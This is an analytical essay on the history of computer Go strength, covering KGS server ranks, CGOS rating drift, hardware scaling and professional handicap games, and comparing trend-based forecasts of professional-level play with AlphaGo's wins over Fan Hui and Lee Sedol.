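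The best fast account rose three grades in the 19 months to March 2012, or 1.9 grades a year. This is about twice the rate Grace found for Zen19 alone, and the move to six PCs probably explains part of the difference. Zen19D won 62% of its first 58 rated games at 6 dan, so its rank was not the result of a lucky streak.

Zen took three years and ten months to gain the next grade. Measured between the dates it first reached each grade, its progress fell to about a quarter of a grade a year, so the slowdown began soon after March 2012. This would have been hard to see when Grace's report appeared in December 2013. Zen had then been at 6 dan for 21 months, which was not yet a worrying delay for a program that had been gaining about a grade a year.

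Monte Carlo programs had known blind spots that may have contributed. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* collected several kinds of position that many of these programs misjudged, and measured whether more simulated games helped them find the right move. If a program misjudges a position however long it searches, a faster computer will help little there, and strong opponents are more likely to steer the game towards such positions. But the KGS ranks alone can't separate this explanation from others, such as programmers putting in less work or using the same machines for longer.

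### Estimates for the years before ranks

Before programs played on KGS, most had no rank, because they rarely entered tournaments with people. For this period Grace used what people in computer Go believed about the strength of programs, with one set of estimates from Fotland and another from Sensei's Library. Together with the later data, these estimates suggest a gain of about one stone a year over three decades.

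That is close to the rate of 0.7 to 0.9 grades a year from the Ing matches, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because Fotland took part in the Ing events and would have had their results in mind. Both sets of estimates were also at least partly retrospective, since Grace took Fotland's from 2002 and the website's from 2013. Fotland warned that the pre-KGS data are poor. The estimates are useful for filling the gap between the Ing matches and the first server ranks if a forecaster allows a wide margin of error, perhaps three grades either way, and does not count them as additional data where match results exist.

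### Handicaps between programs

Programs can also play each other, which is easier than finding human opponents. The Computer Go Ladder, an informal contest run by e-mail and on an Internet Go server, measured the gaps between programs in stones. *The Computer Go Ladder*, the contest's web page, explains the rules. Each program had a place on the ladder and a recorded handicap that it could give to the program below. A programmer who had improved a program could challenge the program below at a larger handicap, or the program above at a smaller one. New programs started at the bottom and climbed until they lost.

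The ladder was too inactive to serve as a scale. With enough games, adding up the handicaps would have given the distance from the bottom program to the top one, and a single program with a human rank would have placed all the others on the human scale. The last full-board standings list 14 programs, with Many Faces at the top, and none has a recorded handicap of even one stone over the next. Several leading programs, including Handtalk and Go4++, are missing. According to the ladder's page, games against people are perhaps the best way to judge how well programs play. The page also refers readers to a more active competition, the Computer Go Server (CGOS).

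### CGOS and rating drift

CGOS pairs programs automatically and gives them Elo ratings. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the highest rating over time, with GNU Go fixed at 1800. Hiroshi Yamashita, who runs the server, describes slow progress on the full board from 2006, when Monte Carlo programs arrived, until 2012, and a big jump in 2016 with deep learning. The server was down from 2012 to 2015, so its ratings can't be used to check the slowdown that appears in the KGS ranks.

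A worse problem emerged in January 2021, in the discussion that began with Yamashita (2021), *CGOS source on github*. Coulom connected a version of Crazy Stone to CGOS that used the same neural network and hardware as one from about three years earlier. He expected the new version to be about as strong as the old one, perhaps slightly better, but it was rated 3618 and the old one 4065. If these ratings are taken literally, the old version should beat the new one 93% of the time. The gap of about 450 points is also worth two grades at the KGS value for dan players, or about two years of Zen19's progress.

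Elo ratings are only relative, so a rating list needs at least one fixed point. CGOS used GNU Go as its fixed point, but by 2021 GNU Go was thousands of points below the best programs. The top ratings therefore depended on a chain of results between programs of intermediate strength, and that chain changed as programs joined and left.

Coulom suspected that this was the cause. Monte Carlo programs had beaten GNU Go easily, and neural-network programs had beaten the Monte Carlo programs easily. Suppose each win rate was 97%, which is worth about 600 Elo points. The neural-network programs are then rated 3000, 1,200 points above GNU Go, and should lose to it only once in a thousand games. Now suppose the Monte Carlo programs leave, and the neural-network programs play GNU Go directly and lose once in a hundred games because of occasional blunders. A 99% win rate is worth only about 800 points,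 so their rating falls to 2600 even though no program has become weaker.

Yamashita had seen something similar in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Ichiyo Shimizu, the strongest woman professional on a list Yamashita had compiled, had a rating of 1578 based on all her games but 1286 based only on her games against men. Women professionals mostly played each other, and their few games against men didn't connect the two groups' ratings well. Yamashita thought CGOS had a similarly weak link between the period when Zen was active and the later periods of Leela Zero and KataGo.

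David Wu, who wrote KataGo, described another reason why the Elo formula fails at this level. Some pairs of programs repeatedly enter the same complicated opening, and one side always makes the same mistake and starts the game behind. In some pairings this might affect as many as 30% of games. A third program might avoid the opening, so its results against the two would not help predict how they do against each other.

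Yamashita tried to repair the ratings by treating the two versions of Crazy Stone as one player. The combined rating was 3778, but the ratings of older programs hardly changed, with one version of Zen going from 3999 to 3968. Coulom concluded that the fix had failed because the Elo model fit the data too poorly. Wu suggested starting games from a large sample of human professional positions, but thought it more important to have a variety of programs stay on the server for a long time.

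KGS is less vulnerable to this problem because its anchors are people spread through a large pool, and it replaces them when their strength changes. CGOS ratings are still useful for comparing two programs that played many of the same opponents in the same months. To place CGOS ratings on the human scale, a forecaster needs programs that also have a KGS rank, earned on the same hardware and with the same time limit, and has to repeat the comparison every year or so.

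### What extra computing adds

Both types of record, like computer-go.info's list, mix the effects of better software and faster computers. At one event in November 2014, programs ran on two-core laptops, while Zen19X had 24 cores in early 2016. To correct for this, a forecaster needs to know how much stronger a program becomes when its computing power doubles.

In *PACHI*, Baudiš and Gailly (2012) measured how much their open-source Monte Carlo program, Pachi, improved with more simulated games per move. They varied Pachi's number from 15,625 to 8 million and kept its opponent, Fuego, at 550,000. Each doubling added about 100 Elo points when the two programs had about the same resources, and about 50 at the top of the range, with no sign of a plateau. They stopped at 8 million because each measurement took 5,000 games, and the longest games lasted more than nine hours.

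Grace reports that a 2008 test of two other Monte Carlo programs, MoGo, one of the best of the time, and the much weaker FatMan, gave similar results. The testers made the programs equal at the lowest level by allowing MoGo 64 simulated games per move and FatMan 1,024, then repeatedly doubled both numbers. Each doubling added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. Grace estimates from these curves that, in the middle of the range, a program has about a 65% chance of beating the same program with half the computing power.

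A program can gain much more from extra hardware against a copy of itself than against a different program. When Baudiš and Gailly ran Pachi on two cores instead of one, it gained 380 Elo points against its one-core version but only 150 against Fuego. They consider self-play results misleading because the faster copy searches the same way as the slower one, only a little further, while a different program makes different mistakes. People play even less like Pachi than Fuego does, so the lower figure is better for games against people.

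The diminishing returns also apply only to the program the researchers tested. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) found that doubling the number of simulations still added about 200 Elo points to a later program that used a neural network. A curve from Pachi is therefore little help in predicting how a program of a new design would benefit from faster computers.

### Why faster computers helped little from 2000 to 2006

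computer-go.info gives a period, from about 2000 to 2006, in which extra processor power hardly improved Go programs at all. Processors were doubling in power every two years, so they became about eight times as fast over that time. Chess programs benefited because they used alpha-beta search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines that can't affect the choice of move.

With the best ordering of moves, looking one move further ahead multiplies the computing needed by roughly the square root of the number of legal moves. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further takes about six times as much computing. A typical Go position has about 250, so it takes about 16 times as much. Six years of faster processors therefore let a chess program look more than one move further ahead, and a Go program less than one. Looking further ahead also helped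 Go programs less, because they lacked a reliable way to evaluate the positions at the end of a line.

This changed in 2006 with UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that runs more simulated games for moves that have done well so far. Extra computing power allows more simulated games, which improve the estimates for the important moves, and several processors can run the games at the same time. A forecaster in 2005 would have been wrong to attribute part of the recent progress to hardware, and also wrong to assume that hardware would never help.

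### Example: from 8 cores to 64

Suppose a program moves from a machine with 8 cores to one with 64, which is three doublings. If the search runs eight times as fast on 64 cores, and each doubling is worth 100 Elo points, the program gains 300 points. At the KGS value of 226 points a grade for players of 2 dan and above, that is about 1.3 stones.

Assuming perfect parallel scaling is reasonable for a small number of cores. Baudiš and Gailly found that Pachi on 22 cores of one machine searched 21.7 ± 0.5 times as effectively as on one core. Using more cores usually meant using several machines, which had to exchange results over a network. Going from 2 machines to 64 added only about 200 points against Fuego, or about 40 points for each of the five doublings. The table gives the value of three doublings in stones under different assumptions.

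| Elo points per doubling | Total | At 97 a stone (EGF, near 1 dan) | At 148 (KGS, 5 kyu and below) | At 226 (KGS, 2 dan and above) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one machine) | 300 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 50 (one machine, long searches) | 150 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 40 (several machines) | 120 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Baudiš and Gailly also measured the value of a handicap stone in games against Fuego and got only about 70 points, which would make 300 points more than four stones. But this figure comes from games between two particular programs, and Baudiš and Gailly expected a higher value in self-play, so it is a poor choice for converting points to human grades.

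Pachi's ranks on KGS provide a check that doesn't use Elo points. On one PC running 8 parallel threads, it held a solid 1 dan. On a cluster of 64 machines with 22 threads each, or 1,408 in all, it was 3 dan. In 2011 the cluster beat the 9p Zhou Junxun with a seven-stone handicap, which would be an even match for a 2.5 dan program. Going from 8 threads to 1,408 is about seven and a half doublings, so each doubling was worth a little over a quarter of a grade, and three doublings would be worth 0.8 grades. Since most of the increase came from adding machines, 64 cores in a single machine should do somewhat better than this rate implies. About one stone is a sensible estimate for the example, with a range from half a stone to one and a half for a dan-level program.

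The choice of conversion also affects how much of the overall progress hardware can explain. Grace judged that hardware could account for around half. If processors double in power every two years and each doubling is worth 100 points, hardware adds 50 points a year. That is half of a one-stone annual gain if a stone is worth 100 points, but about a third at 148 points and less than a quarter at 226. These shares don't include moves to larger machines, which could add a stone or more at once.

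Comparing a program with itself on similar machines avoids most of these conversions. Zen19D reached 5 dan in June 2011 with 26 cores, and Zen19X reached 7 dan in January 2016 with 24. Zen gained two grades in about four and a half years, or 0.4 a year, on almost the same number of cores. Some of that gain still came from hardware, because newer cores are faster and the later machine did not have to send results over a network. Better software therefore contributed less than 0.4 grades a year over this period, which includes the long period Zen spent at 6 dan.

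## Fitting a trend and projecting when programs reach professional strength

Zen's rank on KGS almost stopped rising after March 2012, but games against professionals are a more direct measure of how far the best programs were from professional strength. From 2008 on, there were enough of these games to fit a trend. The projected date for an even game with a 9p depends heavily on which games are included in the fit.

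### Professional handicap games, 2008 to March 2016

The table gives the main full-board games from the list on computer-go.info. The even points use Wedd's mapping, which puts 9p at amateur 9 dan. They are given on a number line where 1 dan is 1 and 1 kyu is 0.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Stones | Program's result | Even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2008 | MoGo | Catalin Taranu, 5p | 9 | Lost | −0.8 |
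| Aug 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8p | 9 | Won | 0.2 |
| Sep 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4p | 8 | Won | −0.2 |
| Sep 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8p | 7 | Lost 2 | 2.2 |
| Sep 2008 | MoGo | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 7 | Lost | 2.5 |
| Dec 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4p | 7 | Won | 0.8 |
| Feb 2009 | MoGo | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 7 | Won 1 of 4 | 2.5 |
| Aug 2009 | Zen | O Meien, 9p | 7 | Lost | 2.5 |
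| Aug 2009 | Many Faces, Zen, MoGo | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 7 | Lost 3 | 2.5 |
| Nov 2009 | KCC Igo | Meiko Tei, 9p | 6 | Lost | 3.5 |
| Jul 2010 | Not stated | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 7 | Lost 2 | 2.5 |
| Nov 2010 | Fuego | Meiko Tei, 9p | 6 | Lost | 3.5 |
| May 2011 | MoGoTW, Pachi | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 7 | Won 1 of 2 | 2.5 |
| May 2011 | MoGoTW | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 6 | Lost | 3.5 |
| Aug 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6p | 5 | Won | 3.5 |
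| Dec 2011 | Zen | Meiko Tei, 9p | 6 | Won | 3.5 |
| Mar 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9p | 5 | Won | 4.5 |
| Mar 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9p | 4 | Won | 5.5 |
| Jun 2012 | Zen | Joanne Missingham, 6p | 4 | Lost | 4.5 |
| Jun 2012 | Zen | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 4 | Won | 5.5 |
| Mar 2013 | Crazy Stone, Zen | Ishida Yoshio, 9p | 4 | Won 1 of 2 | 5.5 |
| Mar 2014 | Crazy Stone, Zen | Yoda Norimoto, 9p | 4 | Won 1 of 2 | 5.5 |
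| Mar 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, 9p | 4 | Won | 5.5 |
| Mar 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun, 9p | 3 | Lost | 6.5 |
| Sep 2015 | Zen | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 4 | Lost | 5.5 |
| Nov 2015 | DolBaram | Lian Xiao, 7p | 4, 5, 6 | Won only at 6 | 4.8, 3.8, 2.8 |
| Feb 2016 | Zen | Atsushi Ida, 8p | 4 | Won | 5.2 |
| Mar 2016 | Zen, DarkForest | Kobayashi Koichi, 9p | 3 | Won 1 of 2 | 6.5 |

Chou Chun-Hsun is the same person as Zhou Junxun, who lost to Pachi in 2011. The table leaves out some games against lower professional grades and two events in June 2011 and November 2012 for which the list doesn't show who played each game.

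### Straight lines through the wins

The simplest projection is a straight line through two wins. MoGo beat an 8-dan professional at nine stones in August 2008, and Zen beat Takemiya at four stones in March 2012, 3.6 years later. The handicap fell by five stones, or 1.39 a year. If it keeps falling at this rate, it will reach zero in another 4 / 1.39 = 2.9 years, in early 2015.

This overstates the remaining gap, because a four-stone handicap is worth only 3.5 stones. The corrected wait is 3.5 / 1.39 = 2.5 years, which moves the date to autumn 2014. Allowing for the difference between an 8p and a 9p brings the date forward by only two more months.

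The next table applies the same arithmetic to other pairs of games.

| Games used | Change in handicap | Stones a year | Handicap reaches zero | With half-stone correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professionals, Aug 2008 to Mar 2012 | 9 to 4 in 3.6 years | 1.39 | Early 2015 | Autumn 2014 |
| 9p only, Feb 2009 to Mar 2012 | 7 to 4 in 3.1 years | 0.97 | Spring 2016 | Autumn 2015 |
| 9p only, Mar 2012 to Dec 2015 | 4 to 4 in 3.8 years | 0 | Never | Never |
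| 9p only, Mar 2012 to Mar 2016 | 4 to 3 in 4.0 years | 0.25 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2026 |

The first two lines end at the same game and start only six months apart, but their projected dates differ by a year. At the end of 2015, a line fitted only to the games since 2012 gave no date, but adding one win by Zen three months later gave a date in the 2020s.

The early games also used much bigger computers. MoGo had 3,200 processor cores when it beat Kim, about seven doublings more than the 22 Zen had when it beat Takemiya. Pachi gained a little over a quarter of a grade each time its cores doubled. At that rate, the gain from 2008 to 2012 on equal hardware would have been nearly seven stones instead of five, or 1.9 a year. The later comparison doesn't have this problem, since Zen ran on 20 cores against Ida in February 2016, although those cores were newer.

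### The same projection from server ranks

Zen's fast account reached 6 dan on KGS in March 2012, after a period in which Grace estimated that it improved by close to one dan a year. From there, the projected date for reaching professional strength depends mostly on how the forecaster treats the professional grades.

| Assumption | Distance from 6 dan | Date |
|---|---|---|
| One grade a year, each professional grade a full step | 9 grades | March 2021 |
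| One grade a year, 9p at amateur 9 dan | 3 grades | March 2015 |
| One grade a year, 9p at amateur 9.4 dan | 3.4 grades | August 2015 |
| One grade a year, champion at 10 dan | 4 grades | March 2016 |
| Steady Elo gain, 9p at 9 dan | 680 points | May 2016 |
| Steady Elo gain, champion at 10 dan | 1,030 points | July 2018 |

The last two rows use the European formula, in which the step from 5 to 6 dan is worth 162 Elo points, and assume that Zen continues to gain 162 points each year. Counting every professional grade as a stone delays the projected date by six years, far more than any other choice in the table. Starting from the slow account, which was 5 dan, would add another year to the rows measured in grades.

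The Takemiya match also provides a check on the starting point. Before the match, ez4u reported in *Takemiya versus Zen19 on March 17* that Hideki Kato of the Zen team planned to use the same version and hardware as the account Zen19S. That account was ranked 5 dan in slow games, and a player taking four stones from a 9p would have an even chance at 5.5 dan. The server rank and the estimate from the professional games therefore agree to within about half a stone, as closely as anyone could expect from two games.

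They also agree about the slowdown. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) says programs were generally weaker than 6 kyu by 2006 and roughly up to 6 dan in 2015. If the forecaster starts at 6 dan in 2015 instead of 2012, every date in the table becomes three years later. If the forecaster starts from Zen's 7 dan rank in January 2016 and extends its rate since 2012, a quarter of a grade a year, the projected date for 9 dan is late 2023.

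### First wins come too early

A trend line fitted to the first win at each handicap can date progress too early, just as the Ing prizes could. Under the KGS constant for dan players, a program one stone too weak for the handicap has a 62% chance of winning at least one of four games, and one two stones too weak has a 25% chance.

MoGo won one game of four against Chou at seven stones in February 2009. Programs then lost their next six games at that handicap against 9p players and did not win again until May 2011. Over the whole period they won two of 13. February 2009 is therefore a poor choice for the date when programs needed seven stones. The true date was probably later, so progress up to 2012 was probably faster than 0.97 stones a year.

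The win at three stones in March 2016 could also easily have been luck. If programs had made no progress since 2012 and still needed exactly four stones against a 9p, they would have had a 21% chance of winning each game at three stones. They played three such games in 2015 and 2016, so their chance of winning at least one would have been 51%. The projections of 2026 and 2028 depend on this apparent gain of one stone.

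The way organisers choose handicaps can also bias the trend if the forecaster records only the lowest handicap at which the program won. Counting every game avoids this bias. According to ez4u, Takemiya's first game against Zen was at five stones, and the result decided whether the second would be at four or six. Zen won, so the second game was at four. Before the match, yoyoma gave Zen a very good chance at five stones but expected four to be very hard. Lian Xiao's match with DolBaram followed the same rule, and the handicap rose from four stones to six as the program lost.

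A close game also counts as a full win or loss. *Densei matches*, a record of the yearly event in which a 9p played the two best programs from a Tokyo tournament, shows that in 2014 Crazy Stone beat Yoda by 2.5 points and Zen resigned. Martin Müller's blog, *Martin's Computer Go Adventures*, describes both games as close. Crazy Stone had been more than ten points ahead before playing some "crazy defensive moves". Zen led by a few points until it made mistakes in the endgame, and it resigned when it was about 1.5 points behind. A difference of two or three points, a fraction of the value of a stone, could have made that year's score 2–0 or 0–2 instead of 1–1.

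### Differences between opponents

The professionals in the table were not equally strong, and their ranks barely help to show who was stronger. On 12 June 2012 Missingham, a 6p, beat Zen at four stones. The next day Chou, a 9p, lost to Zen at the same handicap. Another 6p, Ping-Chiang Chou, beat Zen twice at four stones in 2015.

Comparing programs with one player over time avoids much of this problem. Chou Chun-Hsun lost to MoGo at seven stones in February 2009 and to Zen at four in June 2012. The handicap fell by three stones in 3.3 years, or 0.9 a year. At that rate, programs would reach an even game with him in spring 2016. But Chou had played at least a dozen full-board games against programs by the time he played Zen. If he had learned to exploit them, the programs had improved more than his results suggest.

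Many of the other 9p players were former champions past their best. The website Go Ratings gave Takemiya an Elo rating of 3015 in November 2018 and Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean player, 3566 the following March. The 551-point gap gives Kim a 96% chance of winning and equals about two stones at Ootakamoku's rate for professionals. Takemiya was six years younger when he played Zen, so the gap was probably smaller then.

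In March 2015 DolBaram beat Cho Chikun, a former champion, at four stones. That November it lost at both four and five stones to Lian Xiao, who had been one of the ten highest-rated players in the world that summer, although his grade of 7p was lower than Cho's. So few games can't measure the difference between Lian and Cho, but they suggest that a forecaster interested in the world's best players should add a stone or two to the gap.

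Two extra stones delay the projected date more when progress is slower. The projection based on all professional games moves from autumn 2014 to spring 2016, and the one based on 9p games up to 2012 moves from autumn 2015 to late 2017. At the 2012 to 2016 rate, two stones take eight years, so the date moves from 2026 to 2034.

### Using every game

A better fit uses all the wins and losses. Programs won two of 13 games against 9p players at seven stones, and the average date of those games was October 2009. They won five of the eight games at four stones between March 2012 and September 2015, with an average date of October 2013.

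The KGS formula converts these win rates into gaps. If a program wins a fraction p of its games at n stones, the gap is

n − ½ − ln(p / (1 − p)) / 1.3.

For two wins in 13, the gap is 6.5 + 1.3 = 7.8 stones, and for five wins in eight it is 3.5 − 0.4 = 3.1 stones. Programs therefore gained 4.7 stones in four years, or 1.18 a year. At that rate, they would close the remaining 3.1 stones in another 2.6 years, by June 2016.

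The same method gives a range of dates. Two wins in 13 games are consistent with a true win rate of 3% to 41%, meaning that at any rate in that range, the chance of two or fewer wins and the chance of two or more are both at least 5%. For five wins in eight, the range is 29% to 89%. These win rates put the gap at 6.8 to 9.2 stones in 2009 and 1.9 to 4.2 stones in 2013. Combining the largest early gap with the smallest later one gives the fastest progress and a date of November 2014. Combining the smallest early gap with the largest later one gives spring 2020. Reaching either end would require large errors in both gaps, so the range is somewhat wider than a 90% interval. It allows only for luck in the games and assumes that the opponents were equally strong and that progress was steady.

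The programs did not improve steadily, so a single fitted line rates them too low at the beginning of the period and too high at the end. It gives Zen a 13% chance of beating Takemiya at four stones in March 2012 and a 17% chance of beating Chou in June, but Zen won both games. It gives Zen a 97% chance at four stones in September 2015, but Zen lost. Two lines, one steep up to 2012 and one nearly flat afterwards, fit the results much better.

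Wedd's method treats results as bounds, with a margin of one stone, and works even when the shape of the trend is unknown. In 2012, Zen's wins against 9p players at four stones put it above 4.5 dan, and its loss to Missingham put it below 5.5. In 2015, DolBaram's win over Cho again put the best programs above 4.5, while Zen's loss to Chou put them below 6.5. The gain over those three years or so was at most two stones, or about 0.6 a year. A program starting at 6.5 dan and improving at that rate would need a little over four more years to reach 9 dan. The earliest date is therefore around the end of 2019, though the bounds are too loose to make this a firm limit. There is no latest date, because the bounds also allow for no progress at all.

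### Testing the method on later years

A projection is more credible if the same method would have worked in the past. The Ing matches allow a test if the fit uses only results up to 1997. Goliath was at about −10.5 on the number line in November 1991, and Handtalk's match in November 1997 had an even point of −4.5, a gain of six grades in six years. At one grade a year, a program would need another 13.5 years to reach 9 dan, which projects an even game with a 9p in May 2011.

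In May 2011, programs won one of two games against Chou with a seven-stone handicap and lost one with a six-stone handicap. Their strength was about 2.5 dan, so the projection was about 6.5 stones too high.

A forecaster could have noticed the problem much earlier. The projection has the best program winning half its nine-stone games by November 1999 and one grade stronger a year later. If that were right, the KGS constant for kyu players gives a chance of less than one in 800 of losing all nine games played at that handicap from 1998 to 2000. The slower rate of 0.8 grades a year, from the whole Ing series, moves the projected date to autumn 2014, but a forecaster in 1997 could not have known that rate because it depends on the later losses.

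This failure suggests how much error to allow. By 2000 the best programs were probably near −3.5, two grades below the projection after three years. The line from the 9p games up to March 2012 projected an even game about three and a half years ahead, in autumn 2015. Allowing an error of two stones in either direction widens that to between autumn 2013 and autumn 2017. One test can't establish how large such errors usually are, but it is a better guide than the distance of the points from the fitted line, which is zero for any line drawn through two points.

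The games from 2013 to 2015 test the 2012 line. If programs had kept gaining 0.97 stones a year, their expected number of losses in seven games against 9p players at three or four stones would have been 0.7. They lost four, which would happen much less than 1% of the time. The evidence that progress had slowed was still weak after the games of March 2014, when programs had lost two of four, which would happen 10% of the time if the line had held. It became clear only after two more losses in 2015.

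### Changes of method

The errors in these tests came mostly from changes in the rate of progress, which no fit to a steady period could have predicted. Programs made little measurable progress for some years after 1997. With Monte Carlo tree search, they rose from about 6 kyu in 2006 to 6 dan in 2012, almost two grades a year. Progress then stalled again, and *Learning to Play* (2026) describes programs before 2016 as stuck for years around strong amateur level.

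One response is to average over several such periods. From Goliath in 1991 to Zen in March 2012, programs gained 16 grades in 20.3 years, or 0.79 a year. At that rate, they would gain the remaining 3.5 stones by late summer 2016. This line is less sensitive to any single game, but a stall can shift it considerably. If programs were still at 5.5 dan at the end of 2015, the average would fall to 0.66 grades a year and the projected date would move to 2021. Nearly four years without progress would delay that date by more than four years, because the stall also lowers the average rate.

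Another response is to look for signs of a new method and estimate its effect separately. Go programmers first took an interest in deep neural networks in late 2014, according to computer-go.info. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) noted that improvement in the highest KGS ranks had slowed in recent years and then picked up sharply in early 2016. DarkForest, a Facebook program that combined a neural network with tree search, held a solid 5 dan on KGS, up two to three grades in a few months. Zen briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly also by adding neural networks.

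Uberdude (2016), in *Darkforest and Zen 3 stones vs Kobayashi Koichi 9p*, thought that Zen's win over Kobayashi roughly continued the pace of the Monte Carlo programs in the yearly Tokyo matches, rather than breaking from it. Those matches are a fairly consistent series, since two leading programs play each year and the time limits stayed the same until 2016. Programs split their games at four stones in 2013 and at three stones in 2016, a gain of one stone in three years, which projects an even game in late 2023. But Uberdude also pointed out that by 2016 Zen, DarkForest and Crazy Stone had all added neural networks for choosing moves. A new method can therefore keep an old trend going for a while, so a forecaster can't conclude from a straight line that nothing has changed.

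The group AI Impacts measures a break in a trend by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* found a four-year jump in the ratings of the best chess program in 2008, and no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. In Go, the size of a jump depends on the earlier trend used for comparison. A sudden gain of three stones equals about two years of progress at the rate of 2008 to 2012, but 12 years at the rate of 2012 to 2016.

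Some breaks in a trend come partly from changes in measurement. Grace examined the same jump in the chess ratings and found that the Swedish association that published them had moved to faster computers at about the time a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists that had kept the same hardware also jumped, but by less. Grace concluded that both the new program and the new hardware contributed. In Go, the effects of method and hardware could be similarly hard to separate if a large company entered with both a new method and far more computers.

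Brundage argued that forecasters should track several states of the art, because a small team with one machine and a large team with a cluster can progress at different rates. The professional games from 2012 to 2015 mainly show what small teams achieved on a few dozen cores. They also include only programs that played in public, so a company could make rapid progress for a year or more before it appeared in the data.

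A forecaster at the start of 2016 had two different cases to consider. If neural networks added as much to the leading programs as they had to DarkForest, those programs would go from about 5.5 dan to about 8, and could reach 9 dan within another year or so. This was optimistic, because DarkForest had started from a lower level, where gains are easier. If progress stayed as slow as it had been since 2012, an even game with a 9p was unlikely before 2020 and might not come until 2028 or later. An interval from 2016 to 2028 covers much of both cases, but the forecaster should also publish a probability for each, since a single best guess of 2020 or 2022 would fit neither.

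## How the projections compared with AlphaGo

On 27 January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had won an even match against a professional, Fan Hui, the previous October. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. People had been publishing forecasts of such results since 1997.

### The bet between Tromp and Cook

In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked programmers and others when a Go program would first reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a Dutch researcher who was then 1 kyu, thought the answers were too optimistic. According to computer-go.info, Tromp offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

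The same page puts the best programs of 1997 at about 1 kyu, four or five grades above the level suggested by Handtalk's match against the inseis. If Cook's respondents shared that view, their optimism makes sense, because 1 dan would have seemed only one grade away. But even the match results made the bet look risky for Tromp, because at the one grade a year that programs had gained since 1991, they would have reached his later European rating of 2231, a strong 2 dan, in 2004.

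Tromp and Cook played the match in London in December 2010. They shortened it to seven games and agreed on $5,000 as a reasonable hardware limit. Zen's author declined to take part, and Cook used Many Faces of Go. In a poll in the forum discussion *The Shodan Go Bet* (shapenaji, 2010), 22 of 36 voters expected Tromp to win and seven expected the computer to win. Tromp won the first four games, which settled the bet.

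A year later Tromp played a rerun against Zen, which the American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) announced as a best-of-five match. Zen won 3–1 on a single 12-core computer. Tromp's forecast was therefore right by about a year, and its deadline fell during the fastest improvement on record. Its accuracy depended heavily on the stall around 2000, which nobody could have foreseen in 1997.

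### Forecasts about the best players

Other forecasts concerned the top of the scale. In *Re: Computers and games* (1997), Hal Finney reported the odds on the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game. Brundage collected several later forecasts and made his own the day before the Lee Sedol match. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included a projection in *Superintelligence* (2014).

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Basis | Outcome |
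|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 1997 | Foresight Exchange | 60% chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 | Betting odds | Happened by 2017 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | Superhuman play in four years | Trend in strength | About a year too early |
| Mar 2012 | 22 of 27 voters in a forum poll | 7 dan on KGS within two years | Recent KGS ranks | Took almost four years |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Win over the world champion in about a decade | One dan a year | Seven or eight years too late |
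| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | About a decade | Judgement | Seven or eight years too late |
| Early 2015 | Michael Bowling | Superhuman play in at most five years | Judgement | Correct |
| Mar 2016 | Brundage | "Very good chance" of beating Lee Sedol | Gains from hardware, and expected improvements | AlphaGo won 4–1 |

Yamashita and Bostrom both extended a trend, but their projected dates are about nine years apart. Counting each professional grade as a full stone would explain most of the difference, because it places the strongest professionals nine grades above Zen's 6 dan instead of about four. Bostrom may instead have allowed for slower progress near the top.

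The poll shows the opposite mistake. yoyoma started it when Zen reached 6 dan, and voted for "less than two years". Another participant wrote that "even taking 2 years would be a major slowdown in progress". Zen19X took three years and ten months to reach 7 dan, which fell under "less than five years", the only time range nobody had picked. These voters knew the record well and extrapolated from it sensibly, but progress was stalling at the time.

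Coulom's estimate of a decade appeared in a Wired article that Hot Air's *The mystery of Go, the ancient game that computers still can't win* (2014) excerpted that May. The stall in progress was visible by 2014 and may have influenced the estimate. Coulom's program Crazy Stone had needed four stones against a 9p in both 2013 and 2014. A straight line through the recent games against 9p players would have given no date, so a decade was not an unreasonable guess.

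Some strong amateurs were more pessimistic. In the forum thread *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* (2012), a 7 dan on the server Wbaduk was sure that no computer would beat him for 20 years, reasoning that each further stone was harder to gain. In 2016 the program Zen beat Yongil Ha, a 6 dan professional, in an even game.

Bowling, who had led work on a program that essentially solved a form of poker, was closer. Brundage also cites Alex Champandard's report that game-AI experts, at a meeting about a year before AlphaGo, had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. A trend fitted to the work of small teams could not account for such an effort.

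### AlphaGo against Fan Hui

Fan Hui was a 2p who had won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports ten even games between him and AlphaGo, played from 5 to 9 October 2015. AlphaGo won the five formal games 5–0, with an hour for each player plus overtime, and the five informal games 3–2, with 30 seconds a move. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

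AlphaGo added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. DeepMind trained the first, the policy network, on 160,000 KGS games by players of 6 to 9 dan. It correctly predicted 57% of the moves in games it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier network from another group. The search concentrated on moves to which this network gave a high probability. DeepMind had an improved policy network play 30 million games against itself, and used one position from each to train the value network, which estimates who will win. To evaluate a new position, AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of one fast simulated game.

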